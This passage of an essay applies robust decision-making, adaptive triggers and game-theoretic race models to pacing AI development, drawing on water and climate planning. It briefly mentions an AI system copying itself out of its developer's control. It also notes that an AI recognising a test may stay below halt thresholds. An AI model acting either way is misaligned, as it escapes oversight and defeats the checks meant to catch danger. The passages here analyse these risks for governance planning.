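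Decision-makers can now compare what each strategy gains and loses in each scenario, and ask how likely a scenario would have to be before they preferred a different strategy. They then revise the strategy, often by adding a near-term action, something to watch, and a later action that depends on what they see. The analysts run the new strategy through the simulation and look for futures that would overturn their conclusion. In one early study of climate policy, the analysts ran a search algorithm to look for counterexamples for most of the time they spent writing the paper, and it found none.

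Robust planning takes a lot of work. If planners know the odds well, maximising expected utility is simpler. If they have few options, they have little room to design something more robust, and if they can reason through the situation unaided, a few written scenarios are enough. Deciding how fast to develop AI probably involves enough interacting parts to justify a simulation. Whether planners have enough options depends on who they are, because a government can combine many more measures than a small developer can.

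### Finding where a pacing agreement fails

Suppose a developer and its rival agree to slow down, and analysts test the agreement in 1,000 futures. It fails in 200 of them, either because the rival breaks it and takes the lead or because somebody deploys a dangerous system anyway. The analysts want a short description of those 200 futures. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) calls such futures "vulnerable cases", combinations of uncertain inputs that lead a policy to miss its performance requirements.

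A common tool for this is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with a "box" that contains all 1,000 futures and tests removing a thin slice from either end of each uncertainty's range. One slice might be the futures in which monitors detect a breach fastest, and another those in which the developer has the largest lead. PRIM makes the cut after which failures make up the largest share of the futures left in the box, then repeats the process. It is "patient" because each cut removes only a few percent of the futures, so one poor cut does little damage.

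The analyst has two main numbers to judge a box by:

Coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

Density = failures inside the box ÷ all futures inside the box

In this case the most useful box is "slow detection and a narrow lead", which holds 180 futures, 150 of them failures. Its coverage is 150/200, or 75%, and its density is 150/180, or about 83%. Other boxes would do better on one number and worse on the other:

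| Box | Futures | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Slow detection | 400 | 180 | 90% | 45% |
| Slow detection and a narrow lead | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Slow detection, a narrow lead and a rival that cheats early | 80 | 76 | 38% | 95% |

Analysts also prefer boxes with fewer conditions, since ministers can remember two more easily than seven. Here the third condition raises the density a little but excludes half of the failures that the two-condition box captured. The 50 failures outside the chosen box may have a different cause, such as a third developer who never signed the agreement. To find out, the analysts can remove the 180 futures in the box and run PRIM again on the rest.

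The 83% is a share of the futures that the analysts sampled without regard to likelihood, so it doesn't mean that the agreement has an 83% chance of failing when detection is slow and the lead is narrow. If they had tested longer detection times, the figures could have been quite different. PRIM can also pick up a condition by chance, so analysts often repeat the search on random parts of the database to see whether the condition keeps appearing.

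Now suppose the planners respond by adding on-site inspections. The revised agreement fails in only 54 of the 180 futures in the box (30%), but inspections cause disputes and leak secrets, so it fails in 82 of the other 820 (10%), where the original failed in 50 (about 6%). If *r* is the probability that the real future lies in the box, and the futures within each group are equally likely, the chances of failure are:

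- Original agreement: 0.83*r* + 0.06(1 − *r*)
- With inspections: 0.30*r* + 0.10(1 − *r*)

The two are equal when *r* is about 7%. Advisers who put *r* at 10% and 60% can therefore both support inspections, at least if they care only about avoiding failure. Someone who puts it at 3% would keep the original agreement, but the advisers are now arguing about one fairly specific question. RDM uses probabilities this way, but only after the analysts know which ones matter to the choice.

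### Plans that change course

Many of the revised strategies in RDM are adaptive plans, which specify the indicators to watch and the changes in strategy they will trigger. Several methods for writing such plans need no simulation.

RAND researchers first used assumption-based planning to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners identify a written plan's load-bearing assumptions, meaning those that would cause the plan to fail if they were wrong, and judge which could fail during the plan's lifetime. A developer that paces conditionally relies on at least two such assumptions, that it would notice a breach and that it could catch up afterwards. It can take shaping actions to make an assumption less likely to fail, such as paying for better ways to monitor data centres. It can also take hedging actions to prepare for a failure, such as keeping enough computing capacity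 in reserve to resume training quickly. Finally, it can choose signposts, which are signs that an assumption is failing, such as an unexplained rise in electricity use at a rival's data centre.

Dynamic adaptive planning adds triggers and responses to them. A trigger is the value of a signpost at which the planners take a prepared action. They might agree to demand an inspection if the rival's electricity use rises 10% above the declared level, and to resume training if the rival refuses. They start the basic plan immediately and work out responses to its weak points while it is running. Responses range from small corrections to reconsidering the whole plan.

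*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and human researchers directed and checked, suggests two triggers for AI: systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind scenarios in which AGI is a long way off. An outsider with the data could check for both, but they prompt only a reassessment, so an agency that wanted to act quickly would still need to decide beforehand what it would do next.

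Dynamic adaptive policy pathways, a method with roots in Dutch water management, adds the order in which options run out. Planners draw a diagram like a metro map. Each line is a policy and ends where that policy would no longer meet its objectives, and the stations mark where planners can switch to another policy. Some options are available only early on. A developer can keep a model restricted for a year and then publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), but it can't go back to restricting them once people have copied them. Likewise, building monitoring devices into chips is easier before the chips leave the factory than after a rival has installed them. The map shows planners which options they would lose by waiting.

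For any of these plans to work, the signal has to come early enough:

detection time + decision time + time to carry out the response < time until the old plan fails

Suppose the developer would lose its lead eight months after a secret breach. If monitors need three months to detect the breach, managers need one to decide and engineers need three to restart training, the response takes seven months and the plan works with one month to spare. The plan could fail if detection took slightly longer, even with the same trigger and response.

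### A sketch of an RDM study of pacing

A government or developer that wanted to test a pacing policy might frame the study like this:

| Part | Possible contents |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties (X) | How far behind the rival is; how it responds to a slowdown; how long it can hide a breach; how much extra time improves safety; how often tests miss dangerous behaviour |
| Levers (L) | Length of the slowdown; conditions for resuming; spending on monitoring and safety research; limits on who may use the most capable systems |
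| Relationships (R) | How computing power and AI-assisted research increase capability; how capability and safety work affect the risk of an accident; what each side can observe of the other |
| Measures (M) | Serious accidents; whether a less careful developer takes the lead; delayed benefits; the developer's revenue |

In each simulated month, both developers would add some capability, the rival would keep to the slowdown or break it, monitors might notice a violation, and the developer would follow its rule for continuing or resuming. After ten simulated years, the program would record the four measures and start again with different assumptions.

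The rival is hard to model because its behaviour depends on the developer's. Analysts can partly deal with this by treating the rule it follows in responding as uncertain. In some futures it matches any slowdown it can verify, in others it cheats whenever it expects to hide the breach for six months, and in others it races whatever the developer does. This is cruder than game theory, because a simulated rival with a preset rule doesn't work out the developer's plan and look for a way round it.

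Data would be a bigger problem. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power and investment are useful for prediction, so analysts could set reasonable ranges for those. They also point out that forecasts seldom show how a decision would change the outcome, and want forecasters to estimate how timelines would shift under different policies. A pacing study would need those estimates, as well as data on how much of AI research is already automated, which developers can measure best but may be reluctant to share.

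There is hardly any data on how a rival would react to a slowdown, because there appears to have been no pacing agreement between leading AI developers. The climate study with the counterexample search had far more history to draw on. Its analysts kept only futures in which the model reproduced fifty years of economic growth and energy use. The current AI race has lasted a few years, so a modeller could rule out far fewer combinations, and the results would depend more on the ranges somebody chose. Running more futures wouldn't fix this or reveal a danger that the equations leave out. If the model doesn't include the theft of a system's weights, for example, no theft will occur in any run.

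A study could still be useful without these numbers. If nearly all of the policy's failures occurred when a rival could hide a breach for more than nine months, planners would have good reason to spend their next million on detecting breaches instead of on another forecast of when AGI will arrive. If the failures had nothing in common, a single fix would be unlikely to save the policy. Planners could also ask experts for a simpler model, which would be cheaper to build, but the experts would have to guess at the same missing relationships.

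### What people have done for AI

People have proposed applying robust planning to AI governance since at least 2023, when the Effective Altruism Forum published a two-part series for researchers in the field, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*. The first article, *Model-Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, introduces the methods. The second recommends agent-based models, in which simulated developers, regulators and users each follow their own rules. A search program would then look for policies that could not be improved on one measure without getting worse on another, and analysts would test those policies in tens of thousands of futures. The article gives what it calls very rough sketches of two applications, fairness in AI systems and existential risk. In the discussion, a participant wrote that nobody had yet tried to implement the approach.

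A commenter compared the series with Modeling Transformative AI Risk, a project to turn a map of hypotheses about AI into a quantitative model. The two overlap, and analysts could run such a model under many assumptions. But its planned outputs were probabilities, such as the chance of a given catastrophe, so it would mainly have served planners willing to rely on experts' estimates.

Other work adopts the outlook of robust planning without the computation. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither expertise nor forecasting yields reliable predictions about AI, and recommends scenario planning to complement them. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) proposes that public bodies track AI capabilities, sort AI uses by risk, set conditions on those uses and revise the rules regularly, so that policy doesn't depend on a single forecast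 up to 2030. These principles are sensible, but they wouldn't show an agency where its own plan would fail.

The most developed institutional proposal comes from Isaak Mengesha of the University of Amsterdam. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies have clear internal triggers but assume that prevention will work. If prevention fails, companies and governments may find out how the others intend to respond only during the crisis. His example is an AI system that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. It isn't obvious who should respond or how, and current policies lack explicit triggers and procedures for such a system.

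Mengesha's solution is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans for responding to them. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do, and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the filings and look for gaps, such as a developer relying on a cloud provider to shut something down when the provider has no plan to do so. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to public computing resources or government contracts. Some might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act on their declared triggers.

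Mengesha admits that the panel could choose the wrong scenarios, that regulated companies or officials could capture it, and that organisations could file impressive plans they are unable or don't intend to carry out. Firms also have a reason to stay vague, since a published trigger limits what they can do later. The bonds might help with this last problem, but an authority would have to prove that a trigger had been met, and the company may hold most of the evidence.

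The registry draws on RDM's idea of testing plans against many futures, though Mengesha doesn't simulate anything. The registry might supply some of the missing data, because a filed plan is close to the response rule a modeller needs for each organisation. But rival states are the least likely to file honest plans. Mengesha thinks global coordination is unrealistic for now and would start with domestic registries, bilateral agreements or groups of companies, using compatible procedures so they could join up later.

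Dawn Drescher's *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI Governance*, posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, proposes to build the simulation itself. The project could be open-source software, a consultancy that adapts the model for individual think tanks, or a new think tank. Drescher wants the simulation to cover practical detail as well as grand strategy. After a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, for example, a think tank might have two days to get a prepared policy to the right official, and the best policy could depend on whether the chip factories were intact and which party was about to take office. Written scenarios can cover only a few such combinations.

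Drescher knew of nobody doing this for AI governance, and there still appears to be no completed RDM study of AI development or governance as of October 2026. Drescher gives the idea the highest rating for tractability because the method is well established in other fields. That seems too optimistic, because although the software exists, including the free EMA Workbench, the relationships between developers, rivals and AI systems are much harder to work out. Drescher is more cautious about demand, and warns that think tanks may not have time to use the model. If several of them adopted it, they could also all make the same mistake, whereas their separate plans currently at least fail in different ways.

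### Whether secrecy makes signposts useless

Adaptive plans depend on detecting changes in time, and AI developers and states have strong reasons to hide the most important information. Drescher warns that where everyone keeps information classified for as long as possible, a signpost may change only when it is already time to react. In the earlier example, if secrecy lengthens detection from three months to six, the total rises from seven months to ten, but the developer loses its lead after eight.

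The usual response is to prepare broadly, so that less remains to be done after the warning. If the developer has kept staff, computing capacity and approvals ready, it might restart training in two weeks instead of three months. That brings the total to seven and a half months, which is short enough for the plan to work despite the slower detection. Sarma and colleagues add that planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools that are useful in easier ones, so the preparation needn't match the crisis exactly.

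Two other proposals from 2026 rely on similar reasoning. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports on a meeting of legislators and security experts about warning signs of AGI and "no-regrets" actions that the US government could take. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend measures to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes. Very few actions have zero regret in every future, and in practice people seem to use "no-regrets" for actions that are cheap and useful in most futures, such as training emergency staff.

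Many useful preparations are expensive, and most will never be used. Idle computing capacity costs money every month, and a small think tank can't maintain plans for hundreds of crises. Some preparations may also set off the security dilemma, since a developer could use spare capacity either to respond to a breach or to commit one. Planners would have to include the rival's reaction in their tests, because otherwise they will underestimate the risks of broad preparation.

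Planners can also get earlier warnings by accepting less certain ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival is cheating, and a sensitive trigger fires 80% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the rival is cheating in only about 31% of alarms. With a stricter trigger that fires 50% and 2% of the time, that figure would rise to about 74%, but the trigger would miss half of the breaches and probably fire later. It makes sense to attach minor, reversible actions to the sensitive trigger, such as requesting an inspection, and to save major ones for the strict trigger. Mengesha warns that repeated false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, so even a minor response does some harm if it happens too often.

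Companies and governments could share sensitive indicators with a small group under strict access rules, as Mengesha suggests, without publishing them. This is more plausible between companies in one country, or between allies, than between the United States and China. To monitor a hostile rival, planners would have to rely more on things that are hard to hide, such as large purchases of chips and electricity, but these reveal little about improvements in algorithms.

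If detecting a breach takes nine months and the lead lasts eight, preparing to respond quickly cannot make the plan work. The developer would need protections in place before the breach, such as strong security around its own systems or an agreement whose violation it could withstand.

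## The record of robust planning in other fields

Since nobody appears to have completed an RDM study of AI, most of the evidence on how robust planning performs comes from water and climate policy. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) traces the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's growing use of these methods over 25 years. *Climate Change and Water Utility Planning* describes how the US Bureau of Reclamation used RDM to study the Colorado River and how Southern California's Metropolitan Water District used it to choose triggers. Growing use mainly shows that planners find the methods attractive, because an agency can adopt a method long before anyone knows whether its plans turned out well.

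Simulations allow the cleanest comparisons because researchers can run every strategy through the same futures. Researchers need experiments to learn whether the method changes people's choices, and real cases to learn how a plan fares once budgets and politics get involved.

### Robust and optimal strategies near a threshold

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) uses a simple computer model of a lake. A planner wants to add pollution without making the lake eutrophic, which means that algae take over and use up the oxygen, possibly irreversibly. The planner knows little about the pollution level at which this happens.

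Lempert and Collins compared maximising expected utility and the precautionary principle with three versions of robust planning. The first gives up some performance under the best estimate to depend less on that estimate being right, the second looks for acceptable results over a wide range of futures, and the third keeps options open. All three favoured similar strategies. They also found that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one if the uncertainty is deep enough and the planner has a rich enough set of options.

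An invented example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a town gains 1 point for each unit of pollution it releases and loses 100 points if the lake tips. One expert puts the chance of tipping at 1% if the town releases 10 units and 0% if it releases 6. A second expert puts the same chances at 20% and 2%.

| Release | Expected value, first expert | Expected value, second expert |
|---|---|---|
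| 10 units | 9 | −10 |
| 6 units | 6 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Optimising for the first expert's estimate means releasing 10 units, and strict precaution means releasing none. Releasing 6 units leaves the town 3 points worse off if the first expert is right and 14 points better off if the second is. The town has a reason to compromise only because the experts disagree, and it can compromise only because it can release an amount between none and 10.

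An expected-utility planner who gave the second expert a weight of more than about 18% would also choose 6 units. The example is therefore a stronger argument against relying on a single estimate than against expected utility. Lempert and Collins's result, which comes from one simple model, is likewise most persuasive against a planner who trusts one set of probabilities.

### How much the choice of measure matters

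Planners who use different robustness measures may rank the same strategies differently. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, tested how often this happens in three water systems:

- In Adelaide, Australia, they compared 72 plans for expanding the water supply in 125 futures, by the share of years in which supply met demand.
- At Lake Como in Italy, they compared 19 policies for releasing water in 28 futures. Keeping the lake high helps farmers downstream but raises the risk of flooding in the city of Como.
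- On the Waas, a hypothetical river based on part of the Rhine delta, they compared 11 flood-protection plans in 3,000 futures, by damage and casualties.

For each pair of measures, they calculated the share of strategy pairs that both measures ranked in the same order. The table gives some of the results. "Average" is the mean over all futures, weighted equally. "Best case" ranks strategies by their best outcome. "Steadiness" adds up how far a strategy falls below its own median result in the worse half of futures.

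| Measures compared | Adelaide, supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Waas, damage | Waas, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Minimax regret and average | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Maximin and average | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Maximin and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Minimax regret and steadiness | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

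Maximin stands out in Adelaide because many of the plans met demand in no year of the worst future. It gave all of these plans a score of zero, ranking them equally however well they did in other futures. A tie under one measure counts as disagreement if the other measure separates the two plans, so 46% agreement doesn't mean that the rules reversed the order of the other 54% of pairs. Anderson and Zachary's objection to maximin, that one disaster scenario can decide everything, evidently applies to real water systems too.

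The 6% for irrigation at Lake Como is closer to a true reversal. A policy scores well on steadiness if its results are predictable, even if they are predictably poor, whereas minimax regret compares its results with what other policies would have delivered. McPhail and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the climate projections, which consistently suggest less water in summer but differ in when the shortage comes. A planner who asked for a "robust" irrigation policy without defining the word could therefore have received nearly opposite advice from two competent analysts.

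The agreement between minimax regret and a plain average is more reassuring, since it never falls below 89%. In these systems, a planner who refused to use probabilities would have ranked most strategies in much the same order as a planner who gave every future the same probability. The two planners could still make different final choices. The 19 policies at Lake Como form 171 pairs, so even 98% agreement leaves three or four pairs that the two methods rank differently, and one of those pairs could be the top two policies.

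McPhail and colleagues leave info-gap out of their comparison because they share Sniedovich's objection to it. They also leave satisficing out of the published rankings, but cite an earlier study in which Herman and colleagues compared two satisficing measures with two regret measures. The two regret measures tended to agree, but the choice among all four measures could still change the decision significantly.

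Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016) point out in *How robust is a robust policy?* that the triggers for changing course in an adaptive plan also depend on which measure of robustness planners use, and that planners have had little guidance on choosing one. McPhail and colleagues suggest satisficing when there is a hard limit, such as a city running out of water, and regret when planners worry about overspending on plants they may not need. The worse a failure would be, the more weight the measure should give to bad futures.

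The choice of which futures to test against can also matter. *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (2020) measured this using a lake problem and found that the choice strongly affects each strategy's robustness score. A planner can still choose between strategies if all the scores move together, but a claim such as "this plan succeeds in 80% of futures" is nearly meaningless on its own.

### Experiments on scenarios and forecasts

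Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several objectives and a lot of uncertainty. All participants used a computer tool that encouraged them to explore many options. The tool presented the uncertainty to one group as scenarios and to the other as forecasts.

People in the scenario group were significantly more likely to choose strategies that performed well over the full range of uncertainty. Gong and colleagues attribute this largely to the group's greater attention to the worst futures. The study is one of the more direct tests of the approach, because the groups faced the same problem and differed in how they saw the uncertainty.

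*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' description of the research project, starts from the broader idea that scenarios help decision-makers restructure a decision by designing additional and adaptive options. The experiment gives this idea less support, since both groups explored the options in much the same way. Its outcome of interest was also whether participants chose a robust strategy. Those who did made better decisions only if robust strategies are better, which critics of robust planning dispute.

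Other studies have mixed results. When Phadnis et al. (2017) reviewed research on scenario planning and managers' judgement, they found only three experiments, all with students. Two reached opposite conclusions about its effect on confidence. The third found less framing bias (being swayed by how a problem is worded) and better decisions, but the participants rated their own decisions. Phadnis et al. then ran three field studies with infrastructure experts, in which using scenarios changed the experts' judgements and made them more likely to prefer flexible investments. They also cite a field study that linked scenario planning to faster company growth, although successful companies may have more time and money for planning.

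The clearest negative result comes from business forecasting. In *Why providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, people predicted demand for products and decided how much to produce. Giving them scenarios made their production decisions worse and did not reduce their overconfidence. They seemed to discount whichever scenario conflicted with the latest demand figures, so they became even more likely to see trends in random changes in demand. Someone planning for AI could make the same mistake by dismissing the slow-progress scenario after a month of impressive new models.

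Werner et al. (2013) held a workshop on running reservoirs and found that participants used forecasts but generally didn't use the probabilities in them to limit the risk of extreme outcomes. Scenarios might correct this neglect. According to a talk reported in Maven's Notebook's *Considering the role of individual cognition when using scenarios* (2023), concrete scenarios can draw attention to unlikely disasters that decision-makers neglect, but can also mislead them into thinking those disasters are likelier than they are.

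### A water agency that tried the whole method

The best-documented attempt to measure RDM's effect on real decision-makers involved the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplied water to about 800,000 people in Southern California. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes the analysis. The agency's 2005 plan relied on pumping 75% more groundwater and recycling more than six times as much wastewater by 2025, but the agency had not yet considered climate change.

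RAND's analysts tested the plan in 200 futures, all with declining rainfall, and counted it as a failure if total costs to 2040 exceeded $3.75 billion. The unchanged plan failed in nearly 120 of them. In most of the failures, rainfall fell sharply, climate change greatly reduced imported supplies, and less water seeped into the ground.

The analysts then let the plan adapt. If the agency's average reserve over five years fell below a set level, it would invest in water efficiency and capture more storm water. This cut failures from about 120 to 30 without any extra spending at the start. Making all the proposed improvements immediately removed nearly all the failures, but RAND warned that this could demand too much staff time and political capital. *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2008) reports that the analysis helped the agency decide to invest more in efficiency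 soon and to monitor and adapt later.

The drop from 120 to 30 occurred in a simulation, where the agency takes the planned action whenever its reserve falls below the trigger and no elections or lawsuits interfere. The sample also left out every future in which rainfall held steady or rose.

RAND also studied how people responded to these methods. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents workshops in which agency staff, local elected officials and community members saw the results and answered questions during the sessions. The first three workshops compared traditional written scenarios, probabilistic forecasts and robust decision making (RDM). Participants agreed strongly that RDM's scenarios gave them results they could use in planning, but agreed only somewhat that traditional scenarios did. They strongly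 disagreed that RDM's scenarios were easy to explain to decision-makers. They rated RDM and traditional scenarios equally on whether the information helped them improve the plan.

After the fourth workshop, which covered adaptive strategies, 35% of participants thought the consequences of bad climate change were more serious than before, 40% thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely, and 75% thought its planners were better able to manage the effects. Support for early investment in efficiency also rose.

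These answers show that the analysis changed people's minds, at least briefly, but it is harder to tell whether their new views were more accurate. The 40% may have learned something from the climate projections, or may have found dry futures more believable because they had just looked at so many of them. The greater confidence in the planners could also be justified, or the exercise may simply have reassured people. Lempert and his colleagues were evaluating a method they had helped develop, and he gives the percentages without saying how many people took part.

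### When the triggers fired

Plans in London and on the Colorado River have been running long enough to show what happens when conditions change. England's Environment Agency adopted the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012, with ten indicators to monitor, including sea level and the condition of flood defences. Monitoring these indicators led the agency, after its first ten-year review, to bring forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. We can't yet say that the earlier deadline has prevented any damage, and may never be able to, because that would take a flood that defences built on the original schedule would have failed to stop.

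The triggers for water cuts on the Colorado River came under more strain. In 2007 the US government, after negotiating with the seven states that share the river, tied cuts in water deliveries to the level of Lake Mead, the country's largest reservoir. The first cuts would begin if officials projected a level of 1,075 feet or lower. Conditions on the river were worse than the negotiators had hoped, and in 2019 the states added further cuts before the first trigger had been met. It was met in August 2021, and the cuts took effect the next year as planned. Yet in June 2022 the Bureau of Reclamation called for savings of another two to four million acre-feet, several times the cuts then in force.

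The 2007 rules predate the Bureau's RDM study of the Colorado River, so they test triggers more than RDM. Everybody could see the signpost, the trigger worked, and the parties carried out the response, but the response was too small. They then had to negotiate in a crisis, which agreeing on triggers beforehand was supposed to avoid. Still, the states might have started from a worse position without the 2007 rules, and there is no comparable case to check this against.

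The main gap in the evidence is that no controlled study appears to have compared floods, shortages or costs at agencies that used robust planning with those at similar agencies that didn't. Even basic information on how agencies use these methods is patchy. *Navigating the Unknown* (Maven's Notebook, 2023) reports that reviewers in California's Delta planned a survey and interviews to learn how agencies there were using scenarios and applying them to policy. Lempert's recent case for these methods is based on learning, deliberation and trust, and the workshops support that case better than they support any claim about fewer disasters.

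### What carries over to AI

Water planners have much better models than AI planners do. The Inland Empire analysts combined projections from 21 climate models with local weather records and an established program for simulating water systems. The results could still be wrong, but other specialists could check each part against measurements. An equivalent model of an AI race would rest mostly on its builders' judgement, so RDM's success at finding weaknesses in water plans doesn't show that it would find the important ones in a pacing agreement.

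Rivals and AI systems can also change their behaviour in response to a plan, which droughts cannot do. An agency can publish the reserve level at which it will act without affecting the rainfall. If a developer announces that it will demand an inspection when a rival's electricity use rises by 10%, the rival can stop at 9% or move the work elsewhere. An AI system that recognises a test may similarly stay below the level that would trigger a halt. The improvement from 120 failures to 30 therefore probably overstates what adaptive planning could achieve against an opponent. The Colorado River is a somewhat better comparison, because its planners had to deal with seven states that each wanted more water. However, those states share a legal system, and nobody can hide the level of Lake Mead.

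A five-year average is a sensible signpost for groundwater, but AI developers have gone through several generations of systems in that time. The faster pace would also let AI planners find out much sooner whether their triggers work, and correct bad ones within a year or two if the first failure was survivable.

The Inland Empire agency was also lucky in its options. It expected efficiency and other local measures to cost less than imported water, so acting early reduced its bills and its exposure to drought. Pacing AI development, by contrast, may mean giving up revenue or a lead over a rival. The workshops don't show whether officials would support a robust strategy that requires sacrifices from the first day.

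The simulation results should transfer better, because they depend more on the structure of a decision than on its subject. AI policy may well involve an unknown threshold and irreversible damage, as in the lake model. It may also resemble the Adelaide case, where every available strategy does terribly in the worst future. Planners could follow McPhail and colleagues' advice by setting a hard limit for catastrophic accidents, measuring delayed benefits by regret, and checking whether a different measure would change the choice.

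Scenarios could deepen disagreement over AI policy. In a fishery, people who think harder about the worst case will mostly have the same one in mind, a collapse of the fish stock. In AI, one minister's worst case may be an uncontrollable system, while another's is a hostile state building advanced AI first. If scenarios make both ministers pay more attention to the worst futures, as they did for Gong and colleagues' participants, the first may become keener to pause and the second keener to race.

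## Formal models of races against an unknown rival

A rival, unlike a drought, can respond to the developer's strategy, so planners have to work out the two sides' strategies together. Game theorists do this by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. A game may have several equilibria, and game theory often doesn't determine which one people will reach. Theorists can use a model to prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions fit AI. Recent models of AI races lead to nearly opposite conclusions about whether rivals will hold back, so it matters which assumptions produce each one.

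### Why assuming the worst can backfire

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Maximin works well in such games because a rival pursuing its own interests will also do the developer as much harm as it can. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that if both players in a finite zero-sum game follow maximin, randomizing over their options where that helps, the result is an equilibrium.

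An AI race is not zero-sum if an accident would hurt both sides. In this invented game, the first number in each cell is the developer's payoff and the second is the rival's:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer paces | 60, 60 | 20, 50 |
| Developer races | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

Mutual pacing and mutual racing are both equilibria. A developer that broke away from mutual pacing would get 50 instead of 60, and one that slowed down alone during a race would get 20 instead of 30. A developer that follows maximin will race, because the worst payoff from racing is 30 and the worst from pacing is 20. If both developers follow maximin, each gets 30 instead of the 60 it would get from mutual pacing.

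The mistake is to assume the rival would hurt itself to hurt the developer. If the developer paces, the rival can leave it with 20 by racing, but the rival then gets 50 instead of the 60 it would get by pacing. The rival might still race out of fear or because it misjudges the developer, but a developer that puts the chance of this below 50% does better by pacing.

Planners can be cautious about the facts without making this assumption. In 2006 Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas proposed "robust games", in which the players don't know the exact payoffs and have no agreed probabilities for them. Each player prepares for the worst payoffs in the possible range, but takes the other players' strategies as given instead of assuming the most harmful ones. Aghassi and Bertsimas proved that such a game has an equilibrium if it has finitely many players and options and bounded payoffs.

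Suppose nobody knows how dangerous mutual racing is, so its payoff could be anywhere from 10 to 30. If both sides plan for 10, each does better by pacing whether the other paces (60 against 50) or races (20 against 10), and mutual pacing becomes the only equilibrium. Pessimism now leads the developer to pace rather than race because it concerns the technology instead of the rival.

### Trading safety for speed

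Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential early model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down:

performance = capability − safety

The team with the highest performance always wins. Its safety level is the probability that its system works without a disaster, which would hurt everyone equally. Enmity, which also has a maximum of 1, measures how much a team minds when a rival wins safely.

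*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives formulas for this case when the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.6. Losing to a safe leader is worth 40% as much to the laggard as winning safely, so the laggard will cut its safety to 40% of the leader's. To stay in front, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, and the laggard chooses 0.2. The leader uses its whole head start for safety and still has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. With a lead of 0.6 it could be completely safe, and with a lead of 0.1 the chance of disaster would be about 83%.

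Emery-Xu and colleagues' own model lets the weaker performer win sometimes. With *k* for performance, state *i* beats state *j* with probability:

P(*i* wins) = e^(*m* × *k*ᵢ) / (e^(*m* × *k*ᵢ) + e^(*m* × *k*ⱼ))

This is called a contest function, and *m* is the race's decisiveness. If *m* is 0, the result is a coin toss. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and an 88% chance when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's.

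A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − η if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where η is enmity. With *s* for safety, its expected payoff is:

U = *s*ᵢ × P(*i* wins) + (1 − η) × *s*ⱼ × P(*j* wins)

Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which each state's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. They compare three conditions that differ in what the states know about these capabilities.

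If neither state knows even its own capability, both choose the same safety level. Each has an even chance of being behind and can't tell whether cutting corners would help. This condition is never riskier than the next one. It is mostly a benchmark, though, since real states know something about their own programmes.

If each state knows only its own capability, stronger states choose more safety because they expect to be ahead anyway. The danger comes from weak states that cut safety heavily and then win. In a very decisive race, this happens only when both states are weak.

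If both states' capabilities are public, how much safety each state sacrifices depends on the gap between them. When the gap is wide, the laggard has little to gain by sacrificing safety, and the leader can be careful without much risk of being overtaken. Both sacrifice safety to get ahead when they are nearly level.

Public knowledge of capabilities therefore makes some races safer and others more dangerous, and decisiveness determines which effect is larger. In a near tie, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by about *m*/4 times the size of the cut. A cut of 0.01 adds roughly 5 percentage points when *m* is 20 but only half a point when *m* is 2. States that know they are level therefore become much more careful as decisiveness falls. A state that doesn't know its rival's capability has to consider many possible rivals, most of them too far ahead or behind for a small cut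 to matter, so its choice changes more slowly.

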